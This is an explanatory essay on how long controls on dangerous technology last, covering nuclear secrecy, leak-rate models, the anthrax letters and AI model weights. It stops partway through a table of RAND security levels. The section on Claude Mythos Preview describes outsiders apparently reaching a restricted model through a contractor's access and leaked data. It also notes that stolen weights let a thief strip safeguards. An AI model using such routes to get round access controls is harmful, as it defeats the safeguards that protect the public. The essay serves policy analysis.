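# Whether controlled access to dangerous technology can last

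## What is controlled, against whom, and what counts as lasting

Access control is any rule, lock, licence or secret meant to keep a technology from some actors while others go on using it. Governments apply it to enriched uranium, missile parts and warhead designs. AI companies apply it to the inner workings of their models, and lately to whole models that can break into computers. People have asked how long such controls can hold against determined actors since about the time of the first atomic bomb, and the bomb's history supports two opposite answers.

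In June 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, told their government that secrecy would not protect the country for long. Their paper, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), argued that the basic physics was common knowledge, that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years, and that no country could monopolise the world's uranium. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified papers on the test, recounts that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb three days before the White House announced the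 explosion. President Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public that the development of the weapon by other nations "was to be expected".

Yet more than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Chicago scientists were right about the monopoly, but it would have been wrong to infer that every country would get the bomb.

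### What a control holds back, and from whom

Controls can apply to five kinds of thing. The first is a material, such as uranium, which inspectors can count because it has weight and has to be transported. The second is a device, such as a centrifuge or an advanced computer chip, made in a factory that somebody can license or watch. The third is written information, which includes blueprints, computer code and the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The fourth is people's skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice and have not fully written down, perhaps because nobody could. The fifth and newest is the hosted service, a technology that stays on its owner's machines while customers use it over a network.

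Policy has long treated the parts of a dangerous technology separately. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would receive scientific knowledge first, industrial know-how later and knowledge of how to build the bomb last, with a separate timetable for mines and plants. For AI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses withholding chips, model weights, algorithms and training data, each by different means.

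A control can fail through a leak, theft or independent reproduction. In a leak, someone with permission to hold a controlled item lets it out, on purpose or by mistake. In a theft, someone without permission takes the item through espionage or hacking. In independent reproduction, someone builds the technology without the controlled item. The result need not be a replica, because an adequate substitute, one that serves a given actor's purpose as well as the original, defeats the control just as thoroughly.

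A control can work well against one kind of actor and be useless against another. Export controls on chips, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, may limit who can assemble a computing cluster of several hundred thousand processors, but they will not stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. States have budgets, territory and intelligence services. In *Double or Nothing?* (2020), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery names four ways they acquire foreign technology: they buy it, receive it from a friendly government, steal it, or copy it after seeing that it works. Such copying requires no contact with the controlled item, because for some inventions, including the nuclear bomb, the most valuable secret is that they can be built. Organised groups, such as terrorist or smuggling networks, may have money and patience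 but seldom have industrial support. Individuals have the fewest resources, but there are a great many of them.

### Four stages of spread

Getting a technology is only the start of using it. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* divides the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
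| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, the complexity of the technology, an unsuitable organisation, too little money or industry to absorb it |
| Integration | They rebuild their existing systems around it | The complexity of those systems, poor governance, weak motives, no domestic manufacturing |
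| Stabilisation | Other actors respond, to contain the effects or roll them back | Norms, confidence-building measures, ways of showing that a use is civilian, arms control |

Stabilisation differs in kind from the other three because the rest of the world does it. A state may therefore obtain a technology, master it and build it into its forces, and still gain little once its rivals have adjusted.

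The nuclear record shows how far the first stage can be from the later ones. Between 1958 and 2002, governments or their officials passed on the means of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two ways to make bomb fuel, at least fourteen times. Montgomery sorts the recipients by outcome. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea ended up with weapons. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted what they received, and Libya did little more than unpack a few parts. Algeria, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Taiwan adopted the technology but did not build weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, South Africa and India built bombs without any transfer of this kind. Such transfers were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for building a bomb. However, the tally does not show which states were unable to build one and which did not want to, and Japan and Libya stopped short for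 very different reasons.

The distance may also differ between technologies. Making bomb fuel takes large plants and experienced engineers, whereas someone with a stolen program can have it running on rented computers the same day. Montgomery concedes that digital formats make diffusion much harder to control but expects the obstacles to adoption and integration to persist.

### Fixed capabilities, moving frontiers and copies

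Some controls aim at a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack an electricity grid. Others aim at the frontier, the best capability that exists at a given moment. Toner, who draws this distinction, points out that training the very best AI model keeps getting more expensive, so a government that cares about the frontier can concentrate on a few very large projects. But matching a level that somebody has already reached keeps getting cheaper, and a task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner imagines what would happen if nuclear weapons behaved the same way, needing less uranium and less enrichment all the time. Inspectors would start with a handful of enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

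The value of a lead thus depends on the government's goal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that if AI companies kept their methods secret, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the companies. Those months are valuable to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but much less useful to one that wants to keep a particular capability from ever spreading.

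A second distinction is between revocable access, which the owner can cut off, and possession of a copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, notes that a directive of June 2026 restricted access to a running service, whereas earlier controls on encryption had to contend with software that people could copy and share at almost no cost. Open weights, the trained parameters of a model that its developer publishes for anyone to download, are at the opposite extreme from a hosted service. Nobody can recall them, and a holder who agrees to erase a copy cannot prove it, because the verifiable deletion of model weights remains an unsolved problem, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Physical goods fall somewhere between. Whoever has a centrifuge controls it, but it breaks and needs spare parts, and the ship carrying it may never arrive. Revocation also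 has limits, since customers keep whatever they learned or made before the owner cut them off, and a thief who takes a hosted model's weights has a copy that the owner cannot revoke.

### Three meanings of "lasting"

In the strictest sense, a control lasts only if it never fails. In a second sense, it lasts if it holds until the danger has passed. The date of a military landing, for example, only has to stay secret until the troops are ashore. In a third sense, a control lasts if it holds long enough for other people to prepare defences, even if it then fails while the technology is still dangerous.

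The Chicago scientists thought the first sense hopeless and were already thinking in terms of the third. They wrote that without an international agreement, the three or four years of American lead, and the eight or ten before others drew level, might be all the time available to disperse the country's industry and population. Toner calls the period between a danger becoming foreseeable and the capability becoming widespread an adaptation buffer. A defender-first window deliberately creates a similar period by giving selected defenders a capability before the public has it.

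The A. Q. Khan affair suggests that the same control can fail in the first sense and succeed in the third. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge work, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The design was no longer secret, but by Montgomery's account its users were still delayed. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and did not explain the choice of materials and dimensions. Pakistan took about six years to complete its centrifuge, by the physicist Scott Kemp's estimate, while countries that developed a simpler type themselves took an average of two. Because the network's customers used the same parts in their machines, foreign intelligence services learned what to look for. By 2000 the Americans and British knew of shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo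 of parts from the factory and had it intercepted at sea. Governments also tightened export controls.

Pakistan and North Korea are on SIPRI's list of nuclear-armed states, while Libya and Iran are not. North Korea's stockpile is as large as it is partly because of a better Pakistani design. The control therefore failed against Pakistan by any standard, but it held long enough against Libya. Montgomery even counts the whole Khan episode as a net success for nonproliferation, but that judgment depends on a hard-to-check guess about what Iran and Libya would have achieved without Khan's help.

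### The argument against lasting control

The case that access control cannot be relied on for good has four premises.

1. What many people hold leaks in time, or someone steals it. The relevant quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a control fails, given that it has held so far. Even a low rate adds up over decades unless it keeps shrinking. Franck and colleagues expected wartime secrets to seep out as the scientists who knew them scattered to colleges and research institutes.
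2. What escapes is enough to use. The recipient can fill whatever gaps the stolen plans or files leave.
3. Others reproduce the technology anyway, at falling cost, without the controlled item.
4. One failure can suffice for great harm, either because a single use does enormous damage or because it sets off a cascade, a failure that causes further failures in connected parts.

Therefore access control cannot be the lasting safeguard.

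The first two premises together describe one way for a control to fail, and the third describes another, which works even if every secret is kept. A critic who wants to show that controls hold has to rule out reproduction and also show that either nothing escapes or what escapes is not useful. Alternatively, the critic can deny the fourth premise and accept that controls sometimes fail. The Soviet bomb involved both ways of failing. According to Burr, espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. On that estimate, they would have had a bomb without spies in 1950 or 1951. Montgomery finds it unclear that spying saved them any time.

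Under this conclusion, a control may still be worth having for years, but no one should rely on it permanently for safety.

### The case that controls can hold

Defenders of access control can grant that secrets escape. An escaped secret has only reached the stage of diffusion, they answer, and written information is a small part of what a weapon requires. The committee under Dean Acheson that forwarded the 1946 report tried to put a figure on this. Disclosing what other governments needed to judge the plan, it estimated, might save a well-equipped nation up to one year in a programme of five, and would save a slower programme hardly anything. (The committee also doubted that any nation apart from Britain and Canada could manage the feat in five years, and the Soviet Union did it in less than four.)

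On this view, reproduction gets cheap only where there is no bottleneck, meaning an input that is hard to replace and comes from so few sources that whoever controls it controls the rest. In their 1946 report, Barnard and colleagues found one in uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be released from clay or iron. Franck and colleagues had denied that the Western powers could corner the ore, and the 1946 report looked to an international authority instead.

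Controls are also often strengthened after they fail. Exporting states tightened the nuclear rules after they discovered Iraq's secret programme, and again after they discovered Khan's network. Montgomery calls this pattern "quasi-homeostasis", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis, because each advance by those seeking weapons provokes a response that cancels much of it. North Korea's nuclear programme, a prime target of export controls, still took 20 to 25 years to succeed.

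Many actors that could build a dangerous technology do not want it. Control can therefore work on the demand side, by limiting who wants a technology, as well as on the supply side, by limiting who can obtain it. Sweden, Switzerland, Japan, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and Montgomery attributes much of this to the lack of a clear motive. If few actors are trying to build a technology, few would make use of a leak. Layers of control, which governments repair as they fail, could then hold for as long as the danger lasts.

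The fourth premise can support either side. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposals Toner disputes, hold that AI terrorists could use to cause a catastrophe must be kept from them indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. They can argue that if a single attack could kill millions, control should be tighter. Toner agrees about the danger of a single attack but expects the capability to spread regardless, and would put the effort into preparing for that.

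## How the chance of a leak adds up over time

The claim that what many people hold leaks in time is partly arithmetic. Suppose one person holds a secret and has a probability p of letting it out in any given year. The chance that the secret survives the year is 1 − p. If p stays the same and one year has no bearing on the next, the chance of surviving two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T. Now add a second holder who is just as careful and acts independently. Both have to keep quiet, so their chances multiply as well. With n holders over T years, there are nT person-years in which a leak could happen, and the chance that none does is

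(1 − p)^(nT)

The results below use p = 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The median life is the time it takes for the chance of a leak to reach one half.

| Holders | Chance of no leak in 1 year | Chance of no leak in 10 years | Median life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 69 years |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 6.9 years |
| 50 | 61% | under 1% | 1.4 years |

People and years are interchangeable in this formula, so ten people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk of a leak as one person keeping it for 100 years.

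The formula also applies after a technology has spread. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used it to estimate how long a civilisation lasts when many people could end it. Here n is the number of people who have the means, and p is the yearly chance that a given one of them uses it. As a rough stand-in for n, he counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If all of them had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the median survival time would be about 39 years. Publishing papers on genetics is a long way from being able to end a civilisation, but the calculation shows that the total risk can be high even when p is tiny, if n is large enough.

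### Several ways to fail at once

If time is treated as continuous instead of counted in whole years, a control with a constant hazard rate λ has a chance e^(−λT) of surviving T years, a mean life of 1/λ and a median life of about 0.69/λ. For the ten holders above, λ is just over 0.10 a year, so their secret has a mean life of almost ten years but a median life of only 6.9 years. The mean is higher because a few such secrets last very long.

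A control fails if the technology is leaked, stolen or independently reproduced. If these three events are independent and occur at constant rates a, b and c, the chance that the control survives for time T is e^(−aT) × e^(−bT) × e^(−cT) = e^(−(a+b+c)T). The rates therefore add, and the mean time to the first failure is 1/(a+b+c). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds rates in this way in a model of when to release the weights of AI models.

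Suppose that leaks have a rate of 0.05 a year, theft 0.05 and independent reproduction 0.20. The total is 0.30, so control lasts 3.3 years on average. If the owner stops every leak and theft, at great expense, the total falls to 0.20 and the mean rises to five years. Halving the rate of reproduction would have the same effect without any improvement in security. Secrecy cannot raise the mean above five years while reproduction stays at 0.20, so the fastest channel limits how long control can last. If the rates of theft and reproduction were swapped, stopping leaks and theft would raise the mean from 3.3 years to 20.

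The rates also depend on who is seeking a substitute for the restricted technology. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate one at a rate of 0.95 a year, which takes about a year on average, and that scattered defenders do so at a rate of 0.70, which takes about 17 months. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but a gap of this kind is why restriction can delay defenders more than the adversaries it targets.

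### Estimating a leak rate from real secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to replace the invented p with an estimate. He asked whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He fitted his model to three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI forensic laboratory's production of unsound evidence over several years.

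For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. He chose the largest plausible number of people and the longest realistic duration, both of which make the secret-keepers look more reliable.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
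| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest of these rates, he calculated how large a group could be and still keep its chance of exposure below 5%. The limit was 2,531 people for five years, 1,257 for ten and 125 for a century. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable. At the same rate, a group of only ten would have a 0.04% chance of a leak in ten years, compared with 63% at the 1% rate used earlier.

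The obvious problem is that the FBI rate is 60 times the PRISM rate. For a group of 5,000 over ten years, Grimes's formula gives an 18% chance of exposure at the lower rate and a 99.9% chance at the higher one. In the journal's online comments, the science writer Martin Robbins objected that nobody could extract a general value from three numbers like these. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of a paper about moon-landing theories, but it doesn't much help someone deciding how many engineers may see a file.

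The head counts are also unreliable. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the figure for PRISM covers the NSA's entire workforce, when only hundreds or even tens of people might have known. If 300 people knew, the leak rate per person was a hundred times what Grimes estimated. Grimes overcounted on purpose, to keep p low, but he then applied that p to whole organisations, such as the 411,000 people who worked on NASA's programmes in 1965. The errors cancel only if the same share of the staff knows the secret in each case.

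The philosopher Kurtis Hagen made the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He argues, among other things, that the Tuskegee study lasted 40 years, not 25. Grimes counted from when penicillin became available, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. The longer duration lowers the estimated rate to about 2.6 in a million. Hagen also treats a 40-year secret among 6,700 people as proof that the analysis is invalid. This is too strong, because at Grimes's own rate for Tuskegee, a group of that size has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

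Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. For groups that shrink as members die, his original curves showed the total chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula by adding up the hazard over the whole period instead of using only its final value. The results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions depended, did not change.

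The correction left a different fault in place, which affects very large groups. Grimes sets the yearly hazard rate equal to the chance that at least one person leaks within the year. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the model needs about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, however large the group. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and found that a plot among 886,640 drug-company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. The annual version gives about three years for the same group and nearly the same leak rate. Setting the hazard rate to the number of people multiplied by p avoids the problem and gives a result close to the weekly one. For groups of a few thousand, the difference is negligible.

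It is uncertain how well any of this applies to controlled technology. A scandal comes out only when the public believes it, and Hagen notes that earlier disclosures about NSA surveillance had changed little. A weapon design has leaked once one competent person receives it, and that person has every reason to keep quiet. But someone guarding a design may not share the motive of the people who exposed Grimes's three cases, who were protesting against wrongdoing.

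### The secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that were exposed. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, observes that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still perfectly kept, even if there are many, so nobody knows what fraction of secrets are exposed. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimated leak rate upwards, but thinks his other choices were cautious enough to make up for it.

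The bias can be large. If 100 secrets each have a true hazard rate of 1% a year, about 18 will have leaked after 20 years, having lasted just under ten years on average. A historian who studies only those 18 will conclude that secrets last about ten years, when the true mean is 100. Including the survivors corrects this. All 100 secrets were at risk for a combined total of about 1,800 years, and 18 leaks in 1,800 years is 1% a year. But this requires a list of the secrets that haven't leaked, which only their keepers have.

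Researchers did get such a list for one kind of secret, zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's maker does not know about and that attackers can therefore exploit. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, obtained records of more than 200 of these flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. (That this equals the median for ten holders above is a coincidence.) The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the attack programs built on these flaws lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. RAND found no pattern in which ones lasted.

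If the hazard rate were constant and the mean lifetime were 6.9 years, 20% of secrets would fail within 18 months and 23% would last a decade. RAND's findings are fairly close to this, so the simplest model describes the secrets it studied reasonably well as a group. Assuming the same of centrifuge designs or model weights would be risky. Ablon, one of the study's lead researchers, cautions in the presentation *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the results generalise only to similar datasets.

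Unnoticed failures bias the record the other way. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may still think the secret is safe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiling worry about how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The published record therefore omits both the secrets that held and those that leaked unnoticed, and nobody can say which omission is larger.

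### Shared weaknesses, partial leaks and unknown rates

The survival formula treats holders as independent, and Commey's sum of channels likewise excludes shocks that hit several at once. In practice, ten companies may all store a secret with the same software. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in that software, which attackers have a 1% chance of finding each year. Each company's risk is still 1%, but the chance that all ten are safe after ten years is 90% instead of 37%, because they succeed or fail together. (When they do fail, they all fail at once, which matters for cascades.)

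A leak is more likely when layers of protection share a weakness. If a thief has to get past three barriers, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three fail that year is one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if the same stolen password opens them all. An owner who assumes that the barriers are independent will therefore tend to underestimate the chance of a leak, though the same assumption about the many holders of a secret tends to overestimate it.

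Leaks can also be partial. Commey treats access as all or nothing and acknowledges that partial substitutes would need a more complicated model. Dividing a secret into parts can delay a full leak. If a design has three parts, a recipient needs all of them, and each leaks independently at a rate of 0.10 a year, the last part leaks after 18 years on average, compared with ten for an undivided design at the same rate. The risk of a full leak is almost zero at first, because all three parts would have to leak within a short time, and it grows as parts escape. An owner who doesn't know that two parts have already leaked will badly underestimate this risk.

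Nobody knows p exactly, and this uncertainty also changes the result. Sotos argues that letting the rates vary around the same average shortens survival. He is right if the rates differ between holders. Nine people who never leak and one with a 10% chance of leaking each year are slightly less likely to keep a secret for ten years than ten people with a 1% chance each. But uncertainty about a rate that all the holders share makes survival more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten holders are perfectly reliable or that each has a 2% chance of leaking per year. The average is still 1%, but the secret has a 57% chance of lasting ten years instead of 37%. If it does last, the probability that the holders are perfectly reliable rises from 50% to 88%. A secret that has lasted a long time is therefore probably safer than a new one, even if nobody has improved its protection.

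### Changing rates and eventual failure

Hazard rates also change over time, so the general rule is to add up the hazard over the whole period. Grimes adopted this rule in his correction. If the total is H, the chance of no leak in that period is e^(−H).

In Sotos's model, median survival falls from 600 years to about 190 if the number of holders grows by 1% a year. Attackers who improve at the same pace would have the same effect. The chance that someone reproduces a technology starts low, because building it takes time. A constant rate of 0.20 a year implies an 18% chance of success in the first year, which would have been far too high for a project as large as the atomic bomb. For technologies that are slow to build, a constant rate exaggerates the early danger and can understate the later danger.

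Defenders can improve as well. Suppose a control has a hazard of 0.20 in its first year and its owners halve the hazard every year after that. The yearly hazards add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 and so on, which never exceeds 0.40, so the control has a 67% chance of never failing. A leak is therefore not inevitable if the hazard falls fast enough. But if the hazard always stays above some positive floor of f a year, a leak is eventually certain, because the chance of surviving T years is at most e^(−fT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

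Most controls plausibly have a hazard floor, since there will always be some careless employee or undiscovered flaw. A floor makes failure certain eventually, but how soon it is likely to happen depends on the size of the hazard. A control whose hazard stays at 0.1% a year has a 1% chance of failing in the first ten years, while one at 20% has an 86% chance.

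## Leaks by insiders and theft by outsiders

Most of the rates in such calculations are guesses, and real cases are not enough to estimate them, because historians mostly hear about the secrets that got out. But cases show who lets a controlled item out, how long its owner takes to notice, and how much the recipient gains.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, was less strict. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, believed the scientists would work faster if they could talk to one another, so a physicist in one group could learn a good deal about the whole weapon.

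At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union, and the two physicists had the most to give. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled to Britain, had been passing secrets since 1941, when he joined the British bomb programme. British security officers cleared him more than once, and the Americans relied on those clearances. Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. In the autumn of 1944, while on leave in New York, he looked for a Soviet contact and offered his help. He later said he did so because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check their accounts against each other.

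Los Alamos settled on the principle of its plutonium bomb in the summer of 1944. Hall reported on it to the Soviet Union within months, and Fuchs handed over a detailed description in June 1945, several weeks before the first test. Secrecy hardly held at all against the Soviet Union, although as far as anyone knows it held against Germany and Japan until the war was over.

The owners discovered the leaks late. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, around the time of the first Soviet test, while working through old Soviet telegrams in a project called Venona. He confessed in January 1950 and served nine years in prison. The telegrams also implicated Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and a trial might have exposed the codebreaking. The public learned about him in the 1990s. A fourth Los Alamos source, the technician Oscar Seborer, was not publicly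 known until 2019, when the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him.

If 3,000 people worked at the laboratory for two years each, four spies amount to roughly one for every 1,500 person-years, about 160 times the lowest leak rate that Grimes found. This estimate is probably too high for secrets in general, because it comes from a single case that is famous because its secrecy failed. Still, there is good reason to expect a higher rate for weapons than for scandals, because Grimes's leakers had to go to the public and face the consequences, while a scientist who wanted to help the Soviet Union could give papers to a professional intelligence service that was ready to receive them.

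The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, but historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years, much like Burr, while Montgomery doubts that the spies saved any time. The answer depends on what was holding the Soviet programme back. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium to fuel one. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled the head of the programme telling him that uranium seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. If the uranium shortage determined the date of the first test, even an excellent design could not have been used until there was enough plutonium. The spies may then have spared Soviet scientists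 many failed experiments without bringing the test forward by much.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which about twenty laboratories kept for research.

The FBI spent years on the wrong suspect, a former researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Fort Detrick, Maryland, whom the government later exonerated and compensated. Investigators then turned to a flask of spores at the same institute. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had created it in 1997 and looked after it, but more than a hundred people could have obtained material from it. The FBI collected over a thousand samples of the Ames strain from laboratories and tested them for four genetic markers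 found in the spores from the letters. Eight samples had all four markers, and the FBI traced each to the flask. Investigators ruled out the other people with access by conventional detective work. Ivins died in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, naming him as the sole culprit.

No court ever tested that finding, and the science behind it is weaker than the department suggested. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the laboratory work for the FBI concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, because the same markers might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee found that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and it agreed that the strain was Ames.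 The spores therefore very likely came from a laboratory, but it is uncertain which laboratory it was and which insider was responsible.

If the FBI was right, the control on the flask worked for about four years, and the government took nearly seven more to identify the person who had broken it. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which reviewed Ivins's medical records after his death, concluded that the army's vetting had missed a history that would have disqualified him from a security clearance.

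An insider like this also avoids most of the obstacles that delayed the buyers of stolen centrifuge plans. Someone who broke into the institute would have had a flask but would still have needed to know what to do with it. A specialist on the staff already had the training, the equipment and an ordinary reason to be in the building. Breaking the rules only let him use that training and equipment for something else.

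### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, a defender-first window, it gave the model to selected companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their own software first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that 40 companies received the model. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told him that thousands of people inside those companies probably had access.

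Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that outsiders were using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's environment. According to *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026), the company also said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the supplier's environment. Anthropic therefore confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the access had occurred.

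The rest comes from Bloomberg's anonymous source and from material the newsroom saw. By this account, a handful of members of a private online forum, who collected information about unreleased AI models, gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data leak at another company. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that Bloomberg received screenshots and watched a live demonstration, which is fairly good evidence that the access was real. The evidence about what the group did with it is weaker. The source claimed that its members avoided cybersecurity work so they wouldn't attract attention, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions simple websites they built as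 tests. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

If the account is accurate, the control lasted less than a day. The public found out because somebody talked to a journalist, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published. The episode was partly a leak and partly a theft, because the contractor's employee had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems and the others did not. Khan also got access to Urenco's centrifuge plans through a job with a subcontractor.

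Lindner thought that a leak "was bound to happen" with so many people involved. Whether he was right depends on how likely each person was to leak. If 3,000 people had access, the chance of a leak on the first day would be about one in 30,000 at Grimes's lowest rate, and 8% if the rate were 1% per person per year. A leak on the first day is therefore weak evidence for a rate of 1% or higher. People may well share a login to a famous program more readily than they betray a state secret, because sharing a login is easy and feels like a much smaller offence.

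Lindner went further and inferred that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because the forum's members had help from someone with access, and their success is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service did. But a foreign service would not have shown its access to Bloomberg, as the forum's members did, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that China stayed out.

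### Lost access and lost copies

By every account, the Mythos group used a model that stayed on machines the group did not own. In Meta's case three years earlier, the model itself leaked. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public message board. The leak was obvious immediately because anyone could download them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

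Meta asked websites to take down copies, which could make the files harder to find but could not erase them from anyone's computer. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal request might reach them. Such requests cannot reach a small model on a private machine, and its developer cannot monitor how people use it.

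RAND (2024) counted one known case in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", LLaMA, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral. Both were leaks rather than thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but a theft could go unnoticed, as Fuchs's spying did until codebreakers uncovered it.

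Anthropic has shown that it can withdraw a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it disabled both for all customers. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, this took a matter of hours, and some American partners kept the earlier preview. No order could have withdrawn LLaMA in this way once its weights had leaked. But even with a hosted model, the owner can revoke access only for users it can identify, unless it shuts out everyone.

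### How well AI companies protect their weights

Someone who steals a model's weights to misuse them avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief can also remove the safeguards. The defender's one advantage is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and conspicuous. But an engineer can memorize the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, and take it elsewhere.

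RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It then defined five security levels as a common measure for companies and governments. Each level should stop most attacks by one class. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
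|---|---|---|
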